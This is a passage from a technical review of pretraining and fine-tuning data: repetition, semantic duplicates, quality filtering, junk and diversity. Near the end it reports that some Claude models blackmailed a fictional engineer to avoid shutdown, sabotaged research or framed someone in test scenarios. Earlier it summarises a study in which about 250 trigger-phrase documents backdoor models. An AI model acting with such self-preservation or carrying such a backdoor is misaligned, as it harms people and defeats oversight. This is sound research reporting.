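| Parameters | Error without the fix | Error with the fix |
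|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points |

These figures are for WikiText. The method failed for the smallest model, which did best with about 24 repeats in the full run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shrunken source contained too few unique tokens for that model to learn from.

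The fix's main advantage is that it needs fewer training tokens. Developers can also run trials of several lengths and extrapolate the trend in the best mixture. At 1.17 billion parameters, this became more accurate than the fix once there were three lengths, but the trials of each mixture then used 44% as many tokens as the full run, compared with about 6% for the shortest trial. With two scarce sources, one trial length was not enough even with the fix, but two were enough to find the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model. Most settings had only one run. The team also judged mixtures only by their loss on the high-quality sources, so a developer with other goals might need a different mixture.

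### Semantic duplicates

Web corpora also contain unplanned repetition. Deduplication programs remove documents that share most of their wording with another document, and Lee and colleagues (2022) found that this improves language models. But light duplication does little damage. Chai and Xiong trained models on data in which half of the tokens came from a subset that appeared twice, and the loss was at most 0.004 bits per byte higher than with fresh text. When the subset appeared eight times, the loss rose by 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte.

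Ordinary deduplication misses texts that have the same meaning in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether such semantic duplicates act like exact ones. They translated each of 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German. For each text, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. They compared the gradient of each original with those of its translations and of unrelated English texts.

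In small models, a text's gradient mostly reflected surface features such as its language, and the gradient of a translation could be no more similar to the original's than that of an unrelated English text. In larger and more capable models, the gradients of a text and its translation pointed in clearly more similar directions. The same corpus can therefore contain less independent information for a large model than for a small one.

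Larger models also train on larger corpora, in which near-duplicates are more common. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for all 192 million documents in a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured the distance from each document in a sample to its nearest neighbour. As the samples grew, the average distance shrank along a power law at first, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents. In a corpus of synthetic text (written by language models), the faster shrinking began at about one tenth of that size.

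They summarise the cost in a formula for the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + *r*(*n* − 1)/*K*)

Here *n* is the number of documents in training, *K* is the number of distinct meanings, and *r* is the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. If *r* is 0.1, a model that trains on 100 million documents drawn at random from 50 million equally common meanings gets the equivalent of about 83 million independent examples. A more capable model with an *r* of 0.5 gets the equivalent of only 50 million. As *n* grows, the effective number of examples approaches *K*/*r*, so it can never exceed 100 million for the second model.

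The formula probably overstates the harm. For exact copies, *r* is 1, so the formula would make the 100 million documents worth only 33 million, fewer than one copy of each meaning. Yet Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch was nearly as good as fresh text. One likely reason is that the formula averages gradients for a model with fixed parameters. During training, the parameters have changed by the time the model sees a text again, so it can learn more from it.

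Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats instead, which they describe as a worst case. They drew documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but increasingly raised the loss of larger ones. A developer extrapolating from the small models would therefore have underestimated the loss of the larger ones.

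A fitted law based on compute and pool size predicted the losses with an average error of 0.8%. Estimating the pool size from the average similarity between each document's embedding and its nearest neighbour's raised the error only slightly, to 0.9%. Nearest-neighbour similarity is therefore one of the few measures of redundancy shown to predict training loss. Developers would have to calibrate it with known semantic duplicates, such as translations, before using it on real text, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on a corpus where only the meaning repeats.

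## Language model runs that vary how strictly text is filtered

Unique text is scarce partly because developers filter out most of it. One widely used filtering pipeline keeps about 2% of the text in its web crawl. Whether the cleaner text makes up for the smaller amount depends heavily on how much compute the developer can use.

### How a filtering pipeline works

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, an open pipeline that later studies often use as their baseline. It starts from 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) that Common Crawl collected before 2023, and first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Models trained on text from either of two extraction programs scored at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. These scores are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores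 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

Simple rules then remove pages that are probably not in English, that repeat many lines or phrases, or that contain fewer than two stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "with". A page without stop words is rarely ordinary prose. Deduplication comes after this filtering.

Finally, a quality classifier scores each remaining page. This small, fast program learns from words and word pairs to tell text in a reference set from ordinary web pages. DCLM's reference set combines question-and-answer data for training chat assistants with explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages, which leaves 3.8 trillion tokens.

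### Gains when raw text is plentiful

A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM text, answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. That was 6.6 points more than the best earlier model trained on open data, with 40% less compute. The classifier used to filter the text was the key step, and changing its details in smaller runs moved the MMLU score between 35% and 44%. Li and colleagues also found that small models can be used to identify the better datasets. Across ten ways of curating the data, the scores of models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models.

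*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from discarding less text. Its pipeline deletes bad lines from pages that DCLM would reject entirely. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for models with 530 million parameters, trained on text before any quality classifier was applied.

| Filter design | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language checks only | 42.4 billion | 41.8 |
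| Whole-page rules added | 23.4 billion | 44.2 |
| Line cleaning added to those rules | 21.0 billion | 44.7 |
| FLUX: fewer whole-page rules, more line cleaning | 27.2 billion | 45.5 |

DCLM's rules scored 44.4 in the same test and left 24.8 billion tokens. FLUX then keeps a page if it passes either DCLM's own classifier or a second one that favours pages resembling the training questions of the nine benchmarks. With both classifiers, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens scored 51.9, against 50.5 for DCLM, and it needed only 39 billion tokens to match DCLM's score. Part of this gain, unlike the gain from line cleaning, may come from a closer match between the corpus and the tests.

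Better data has probably contributed more to recent progress than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the public corpora and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small. Newer corpora also benefit from wider crawls and better text extraction, so filtering accounts for only part of the 12-fold gain.

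DCLM's standard tests provide a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens for a training run of 138 billion. A filter that keeps 2% of the pool still leaves 157 billion tokens, so the model never has to repeat any text. The tests therefore measure the benefit of a filter but not the drawback of having less text to train on.

### What the classifier selects

A natural assumption is that a quality classifier finds web pages similar to its reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it does something different. Let *p*_ref(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the reference set and *p*_web(*x*) its probability in the web crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

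*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*)/(*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

The ranking therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio, *p*_ref/*p*_web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the second kind ranks higher even though the first is four times as common in the reference set. A page can rank high because pages like it are common in the reference set or because they are rare on the web.

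The team filtered RedPajama-V2, a 32-trillion-token web corpus, with several reference sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, however, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialised. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) had already found that aggressive filtering could lower scores on a wide range of tasks.

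As the filter became stricter, loss on the reference set first fell and then rose. For two of the reference sets, models trained with the strictest filters had higher loss than models trained on unfiltered text. For an ideal model, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the reference set and the filtered text. The rise therefore suggests that stricter filtering was moving the data away from the reference set even as benchmark scores improved. Both measures improved together only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

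The U arises because the reference set is itself varied, and the classifier in effect filters it as well as the web. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by classifier score. With stricter filtering, loss kept falling on the top group but rose sharply on the bottom group, which contains the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gives the U. The top group was also closest in meaning to ARC-Easy.

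A method designed to reproduce the reference set gave lower loss on OpenOrca, a varied reference set, but lower benchmark scores than the classifier did.

A model trained on filtered text can even outperform one trained on the filter's reference set. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus and treated this much larger selection as a new reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. A second classifier, trained with the new reference set, then selected the top 1% of the corpus, and a model trained on that selection reached 53.8%. Both models trained for the same length without repeating text. Because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, this is close to a comparison between a loose filter and a strict one. It does not show that filtered web text would beat an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

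### Quality as ease of learning

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that does not depend on a reference set. It compares two models trained on equal amounts of text, one from a clean corpus and one from a dirty corpus, by testing both on new dirty text. The clean corpus is better conditioned if the model trained on it does at least as well as the other. With perfect training and plenty of data, the model trained on dirty text would have the advantage, because its training text matches the test. A clean corpus can be better conditioned only because real training is imperfect and some text is easier to learn from.

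The first test of this definition used corpora in which a known share of documents had their tokens in random order. Models trained on corpora with less shuffling usually did better on more heavily shuffled text than models trained on that text. The exception was models trained with no shuffled documents. The pattern changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so small models can be used to estimate it. With longer training, the effect appeared in fewer pairs of corpora.

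When text was ranked by a quality classifier instead, training on high-scoring pages did not generally make a model better at predicting low-scoring ones. The classifier's scores therefore reflect topic and style more than ease of learning. They can still be useful to a developer whose users ask questions like those in the benchmarks.

### When unfiltered text wins

The studies so far compare filters for a fixed amount of training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) instead asked how low the loss could go on each dataset with unlimited compute. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and made five filtered versions of it.

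| Filter | Tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, using many training lengths and repeating the text as needed. The main measure was average loss on three other corpora. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered web text and the third is synthetic, so the tests did not favour unfiltered pages.

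The 15-million-parameter model performed worse when trained on unfiltered text than with any of the four looser filters, and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. Models with 330 million parameters or more also performed worse on unfiltered text at first, but eventually did better than with any of the five filters. Larger models reached this point earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, and loss with unfiltered training had not yet levelled off as models grew. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

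The DCLM version may have performed worse simply because 14 million tokens is very little text for a large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still performed better with enough compute.

The choice of weight decay may have favoured the unfiltered text. The team tuned it only between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 worked best for their two largest models on 200 million tokens. Most of the filtered versions had fewer tokens than that, and long runs repeated them many times. Stronger weight decay might have lowered the best losses for the filtered versions and delayed the crossing points.

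Larger pools also delayed the point at which training on the whole pool overtook training on its RefinedWeb version. The next table shows when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool first beat the best result the same model achieved with any length of training on the RefinedWeb version.

| Unfiltered pool | Passes needed | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion |
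| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model had a crossing point with the smallest pool but not with the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the result holds across pool sizes only if the model grows with the pool.

### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. The first was strings from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 random words, which contain nothing useful. The second was new web pages with their words in random order. At most, they added eight shuffled tokens for every token in the pool, so only 11% of the training text was intact.

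Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. Random strings did less harm to larger models, and at some settings a small amount slightly improved the results, perhaps by reducing overfitting. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages added to the original pool than with the pool alone, except when the amount added was the highest tested. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped.

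A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. If the words on a page about France are in random order, a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related. Large models are apparently better at using this information without learning word order from the shuffled text.

A model can treat shuffled and normal documents differently only after seeing enough of a document to recognise which kind it is. At the first word, nothing indicates whether the rest is shuffled, so the model has to allow for both possibilities. The advantage from shuffled pages disappeared when the team measured loss only on the first token of normal documents. Longer texts contain enough clues for the model to tell, so this limitation matters little in practice.

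### Why size might matter

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model of capacity to explain why junk data harms small models but not large ones. In it, a network has a limited number of slots, each of which can store one pattern. The training data mix several tasks, some useful and some junk, and each example's input reveals its task. A network with a slot for every pattern learns all the tasks perfectly, so the junk does no harm. When there are too few slots, training keeps the patterns that reduce total error the most, and a common junk pattern can displace a rarer useful one.

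The mathematical version uses a linear network, whose number of slots is its rank *r*. Each pattern has a strength σ that depends on how common it is and how large its effects are. Ordered from strongest to weakest, the error from missing capacity is

σ²_(*r*+1) + σ²_(*r*+2) + …

Suppose three patterns have σ² of 5, 3 and 1, and the second is junk. A network with two slots stores the first two and misses the useful third, which adds 1 to its error. A network with three slots stores all three and avoids this error.

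This fits the finding by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) that junk reduces how much knowledge a small model can store. But the theoretical model assumes unlimited data and perfectly separable tasks, so it explains why junk might become harmless, not why shuffled pages help. It also leaves out the compute that a large model still spends on junk in each training pass.

### Projecting to all of Common Crawl

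Mohri and colleagues extrapolated their crossing points to the full 240-trillion-token pool in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both methods predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

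The projection looks less practical when model size is considered. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the pool. Using the same compute in four passes would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

The fits had an R² above 0.99, but they used pools of at most 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 the size of the target. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how far equally good scaling fits can diverge over a much shorter extrapolation. Duplicates add uncertainty because they are rarer in small samples. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of DCLM text from one pool and 83% from a pool 20 times as large. The share grew more slowly in RefinedWeb. Duplication could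 therefore shrink strictly filtered corpora more than loosely filtered ones, which would favour looser filtering, but nobody has measured this effect on the crossing points. The experiments also used only dense transformers, with no later fine-tuning.

### The case for filtering

Filtering gives a better model for the same compute until a developer reaches the crossing point, and repeating the filtered text can make up for much of what was removed. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM text with RefinedWeb, the corpus from which DCLM's classifier selects its pages and which is ten times as large. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens and varied how many of those tokens were repeats. The scores below are for DCLM text on the 22-task average.

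| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten passes over DCLM text still beat a single pass over RefinedWeb when weight decay was doubled, but at the usual setting, ten passes lowered performance by six points.

This result is compatible with the no-filter finding. Fang and colleagues trained on the larger corpus for only one pass, whereas Mohri and colleagues kept training until the model had gained all it could from unfiltered text. Fang and colleagues expect that when data are much scarcer than compute, many passes over DCLM text will probably do worse than a few passes over RefinedWeb. Their larger corpus was also already filtered, so they did not test raw web pages.

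*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) gives a similar result for German, a language with less text. It compares a 350-million-parameter model trained for 200 billion tokens on repeated, strictly filtered text with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen text. After fine-tuning, the smaller model gave more correct answers, although its pretraining used about 30% less compute. Repeating a less carefully selected subset worked much less well.

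The best threshold therefore depends on the budget. Goyal and colleagues (2024) argued this for models that match images with captions. In a long enough run, a filtered set did worse than an unfiltered set ten times its size, and they recommended looser filters for larger budgets. Long language model runs have the same problem. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that strict filters remove 90% of the data, leaving corpora unsuitable for runs of 15 trillion tokens. They instead combine several classifiers, rely less on simple rules and add rephrased text.

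A developer can also vary how often each page appears instead of only keeping or discarding it. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models. When good text was plentiful, using one copy of each of the highest-scoring pages worked best. When it was scarcer, the best mix had up to five copies of the best pages and fewer of the others. That mix scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for using only the best pages and repeating each the same number of times.

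The open-source Marin project sorts its pretraining text into 40 topics and five quality bands (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). The team ran more than 1,000 small experiments to estimate how often to sample each of the 200 combinations. Held calls some of the lower-quality text "still useful" because models will have to process messy text in practice.

Better selection can also make the trade-off less severe. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) used a language model with written instructions to turn raw HTML into training text or discard it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM from the same crawl. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also had lower loss, measured in bits per byte, when trained on this text than on DCLM text. Much of what DCLM discards is therefore usable even at small scale.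 However, the comparison was with other curated datasets, so it does not test the claim that training without a filter is best.

### False, poisoned and toxic text

Mohri and colleagues do not claim that every kind of bad text becomes harmless. A large model can learn that random strings are a separate kind of document, but it will learn the wrong capital of France if enough ordinary-looking pages give it as Copenhagen. In learning theory terms, extra capacity helps with irrelevant text, which changes the inputs, but not with false text, which changes the answers that training treats as correct.

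They describe the second with a model that answers a question by looking at similar training examples. The probability it gives to an answer is the share of those examples that support it. Let *q* be the share with the correct answer, *c* the fraction of correct examples that a filter keeps, and *w* the fraction of wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

−ln(*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*/*c*)

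A filter helps only if it removes wrong examples at a higher rate than correct ones, which a classifier that judges style may not do. If a filter keeps 80% of correct examples and 40% of wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.29 when half the unfiltered examples are correct, but by only 0.05 when 90% are. If it keeps 20% of correct examples and 40% of wrong ones, the loss rises by 0.10 when 90% of the unfiltered examples are correct.

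To see how common false text is, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Medical genetics questions had an average of 2.8 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones. The averages were 2.03 and 0.14 for astronomy, and 5.89 and zero for world religions. Most pages did neither. The team chose subjects with rare keywords, so these figures may not apply to popular myths or disputed medical claims, which many more pages repeat.

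False text can also matter when it is extremely rare. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that followed a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of them were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Under the similarity model, a possible reason is that if the trigger appears nowhere else, nearly all the relevant examples are poisoned however much other text the corpus contains, so adding good text helps only if it covers the same inputs.

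Toxic text, such as abusive forum posts, can be a useful example of what a model should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), cited by Mohri and colleagues, Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, removing every abusive page before pretraining could make the finished model harder to correct.

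## Experiments that vary diversity while the amount stays fixed

Filtering changes both the size and the variety of a corpus. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers fix the amount of training and change only how varied the data are. For example, they might compare training on 12,000 finance questions with training on 3,000 questions from each of four subjects.

"Amount" can mean distinct examples, tokens processed or compute, and fixing one does not fix the others. A harder problem is separating the effects of diversity and coverage. Adding medical questions to a finance dataset makes it more varied but also brings it closer to any test that includes medicine, so a gain may come from better coverage. Tests on subjects that no training set contains help separate the two effects.

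### Forecasting with one to twenty sources

*A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (Wu, Yu and Yang, 2026) introduces UNICON, a 41.6-million-parameter model that forecasts quantities such as river flow and road traffic. Its input contains a few examples from one system, each pairing past readings with a later one, followed by the readings it has to continue. The model must infer how that system behaves from the examples, a form of in-context learning.

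One study trained models of the same design on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 data sources, using 9.6 × 10^17 arithmetic operations each time. Models trained on one source forecast that source well and others poorly. As the number of sources rose, forecasts improved for systems outside the training corpus, including air quality, Wikipedia page visits and magnetic storms, which belong to disciplines that none of the corpora covered.

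Splitting the compute across sources reduced performance on each one only slightly. In the 20-source run, road traffic from one Californian dataset received about one twentieth of the compute. A model trained only on that dataset, with the same one twentieth, did much worse on it than the 20-source model. A model that used all the compute on that dataset did only slightly better than the 20-source model. River data from the United States showed the same pattern. Training on the other 19 sources therefore made up for most of the reduced training on the source being tested.

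Wu and colleagues compared particular corpora and say their results do not establish a general scaling law. Adding a source changes the content of a corpus as well as its variety, so a different set of 20 sources might help more or less.

### Tables with many columns

Tabular foundation models work in a similar way. They receive labelled rows from an unfamiliar table and predict the missing labels in other rows. During training, a program picks one column as the target and some of the others as inputs. Each combination of target and inputs is a separate task, so a table with 10 columns provides about 5,000 tasks and one with 20 columns provides about 10 million.

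In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied diversity by keeping a table's rows and columns the same and limiting how many tasks a program could draw from it. With five tasks, models barely beat guessing on new tables. With tens of thousands, they performed well. The pattern held for every table tested.

The team also trained 88 models, each on a single table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. The number of columns in the training table was by far the best predictor of a model's performance, while the number of rows predicted almost nothing. Tables from the same field as the test dataset transferred no better than the rest. One model trained only on the pixel values of handwritten digits could predict house prices in California.

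Building a corpus only from wide tables made performance worse, although these results might suggest doing so. The scores below are R², the share of variation explained, on tasks with numerical answers.

| Training corpus | Tables | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All tables | 1,732 | 0.815 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 1,535 | 0.815 |
| Only tables with at least 30 features | 607 | 0.789 |
| Both filters | 557 | 0.787 |

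Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the program draws new tasks and new rows at every step, so two copies of a table rarely produce the same training example. Narrow tables were weak training data alone but contributed something that the wide ones lacked. However, the second filter removed 65% of the tables, so it reduced the size of the corpus as well as its variety. Cleaning within tables worked better. Dropping columns that nearly copied another column, then skipping tables left with fewer than five features, raised R² to 0.828.

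Shaheen and colleagues think these models mainly learn to find similar rows in their input and combine the labels, a skill that is much the same whether the data describe digits or houses. Language models also have to store words and facts, which they can learn only from text that contains them, so the findings on duplicates and subject matter may not apply to language models.

### Varied words in pretraining text

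In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) pretrained French versions of ModernBERT, an encoder that turns text into lists of numbers, which a small added component can use to classify the text. Each corpus started with the same 105 million randomly chosen words. A program then searched the remaining text for sentences that raised the entropy of the word frequencies, which is high when many different words occur about equally often. For each diverse corpus, the team made a random one of about the same size, and they trained every model for 483 GPU hours.

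When the team fine-tuned the whole model, neither kind of corpus gave clearly better results on six tasks. Models trained on either kind roughly matched one trained on the full 2.4 billion words for 1,775 hours. The corpus could therefore shrink by up to 94%, without special selection, and still give similar results.

The diverse text did have an advantage when the team froze the encoder and trained only the added component. The table gives scores on two tasks in which the model sorts words into more than 130 categories.

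| Corpus size (words) | MultiATIS++, random | MultiATIS++, diverse | MEDIA, random | MEDIA, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 million | 80.2 | 84.3 | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| 230–240 million | 84.4 | 86.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| About 400 million | 84.0 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 59.1 |

On MEDIA, an advantage of almost 10 points at the smallest size disappeared at the largest. The evidence is also selective, since the paper gives frozen-encoder scores only for the two tasks that improved markedly. Only one model was pretrained on each corpus, so the differences could partly reflect chance in pretraining.

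Ranking the diverse corpora by their overall entropy would have predicted the wrong order of gains. The largest had the highest entropy but showed the smallest gain over its random counterpart. The sentences added to the smallest diverse corpus were more varied, because the program had selected them more strictly, but they made up only about a third of its text.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) covers much smaller models, each trained on 100,000 words. Its 189 runs used mixtures of data from different numbers of children. Doubling the number of children lowered the loss on held-out text by about 0.09 bits per word but had no clear effect on a grammar test. With 250,000 words, the estimated effect on grammar was larger but still uncertain. The number of children explained 67% of the variation in loss on datasets left out of the analysis, while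 a measure of differences in word frequencies explained 93%. The number of sources may therefore be only a rough substitute for a direct measure of their content.

### More tool domains or more examples

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can compare more datasets. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to use software tools such as web search, drug databases and stock-price services. A language model created each task by running some of the tools and then writing a question that their output answered, so every question had an answer the team could check. The training examples were successful solutions by a larger model.

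The main comparison increased the number of specialist domains from one to four while keeping the number of examples at 12,000. Other runs added examples without adding domains. The last column below averages the ten scores reported on nine outside benchmarks.

| Domains | Tools | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 174 | 12,000 | 21.9 |
| Finance, medicine | 263 | 12,000 | 26.7 |
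| Finance, medicine, biology | 324 | 12,000 | 28.4 |
| Finance, medicine, biology, academic research | 373 | 12,000 | 29.9 |
| Finance | 174 | 48,000 | 27.0 |
| Web search and browsing only | 2 | 48,000 | 22.7 |
| All four specialist domains | 373 | 48,000 | 31.8 |

Spreading 12,000 examples over four domains added 8 points, while quadrupling the number of finance examples added 5. The third row already shows a higher score than the larger finance set, with a quarter of the examples.

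Better coverage explains part of the gain. The score on a medical-records benchmark rose from 38.8 to 43.6 when medical tools were added to the training set. But the score on a finance benchmark also rose, from 14.0 to 18.0, as other domains took up more of the 12,000 examples, and better coverage of finance cannot explain that rise. The benefit was uneven. The score rose from 32.0 to 50.5 on GAIA, a test of general research questions, but only from 10.9 to 12.5 on software engineering.

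The short training runs weaken the comparison with larger datasets. Every run lasted 300 steps. At the batch size of 64 given for the main model, that is 19,200 examples, so a run with a 48,000-example dataset would have used only 40% of it. Longer training might have made the extra examples more useful. This does not affect the four runs with 12,000 examples, but those added the domains in only one order. A further series covered all 24 orders, but its dataset grew along with the number of domains.

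Chen and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diversity. In that series, reinforcement learning added an average of 4.6, 3.5, 4.4 and 5.6 points with one, two, three and four domains, respectively. The gains did not rise steadily, and the amount of reinforcement learning data also grew with the number of domains.

### Varied instructions and varied responses

A fine-tuning example consists of an instruction and a response, and either can be varied. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared the two using 117,000 instructions. They had one language model write all the responses to keep quality similar. They then drew training sets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples and, within each size, varied the number of topics, descriptive tags, or different tokens of medium frequency. They used medium-frequency tokens since very common ones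 carry little meaning and very rare ones are often names or typing errors.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set. A judge model then scored each fine-tuned model's answers against those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, with 50 meaning equally good. The table shows the change in score between the least and most varied sets, according to the fitted trend lines.

| What varies | Instructions, 10,000 examples | Instructions, 30,000 | Responses, 10,000 | Responses, 30,000 |
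|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +10.1 |

More varied tokens helped in responses but hurt in instructions. One reason may be that fine-tuning usually trains the model to produce only the responses, so they determine how varied its training targets are. Li and colleagues suggest that the model needs recurring wording in instructions to learn what people want.

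Longer responses use a wider range of tokens, and length correlated even more strongly with the scores than entropy did (0.73 against 0.58). To control for length, the team repeated the test with responses of about 500 tokens each, and the trend remained. However, selecting for varied words instead of varied tokens gave no clear benefit, which is hard to explain if a richer vocabulary is what helps. The model that judged the answers had also written the training responses, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

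### Training Claude on advice and principles

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied how far training in good conduct transfers. In earlier tests, some Claude models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

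| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the model only talks to a person who faces a dilemma, whereas in the test it faces one itself and acts through software tools. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test result but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice data had the best overall result in an older version of those audits.

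Another dataset consisted of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave) and stories about AI systems behaving well. None of it targeted the test scenarios, but training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The amount of data does not explain the differences. The advice set was the smallest, and the results were similar when the team repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set.

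Misconduct depended heavily on the content of the responses. Both 30-million-token sets showed good conduct in the same kind of scenario, but training on the one with more ethical reasoning left a fifth as much misconduct as training on the other. The last step in producing the advice data was to have a Claude model rewrite each response to fit the constitution better. For the same user questions, the misconduct rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than demonstrating it. But rewriting can also change what a response recommends, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of explanation.

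The evidence for diversity is weaker. One reinforcement learning experiment added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the same user requests. The model never needed the tools, but its misconduct rate on the test scenarios fell faster, a small but significant effect. Those scenarios also involve tools, so the additions made training more like the test, and better coverage may explain part of the improvement. A direct test of diversity would compare narrow and broad advice datasets of equal size and response quality.

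### The costs of diversity

When the training budget is fixed, each added source reduces training on the others. The harm was small for UNICON but can be serious when sources have little in common. In the SCAN experiments by Moisio and colleagues, for instance, unrelated variety lowered accuracy on a held-out verb.

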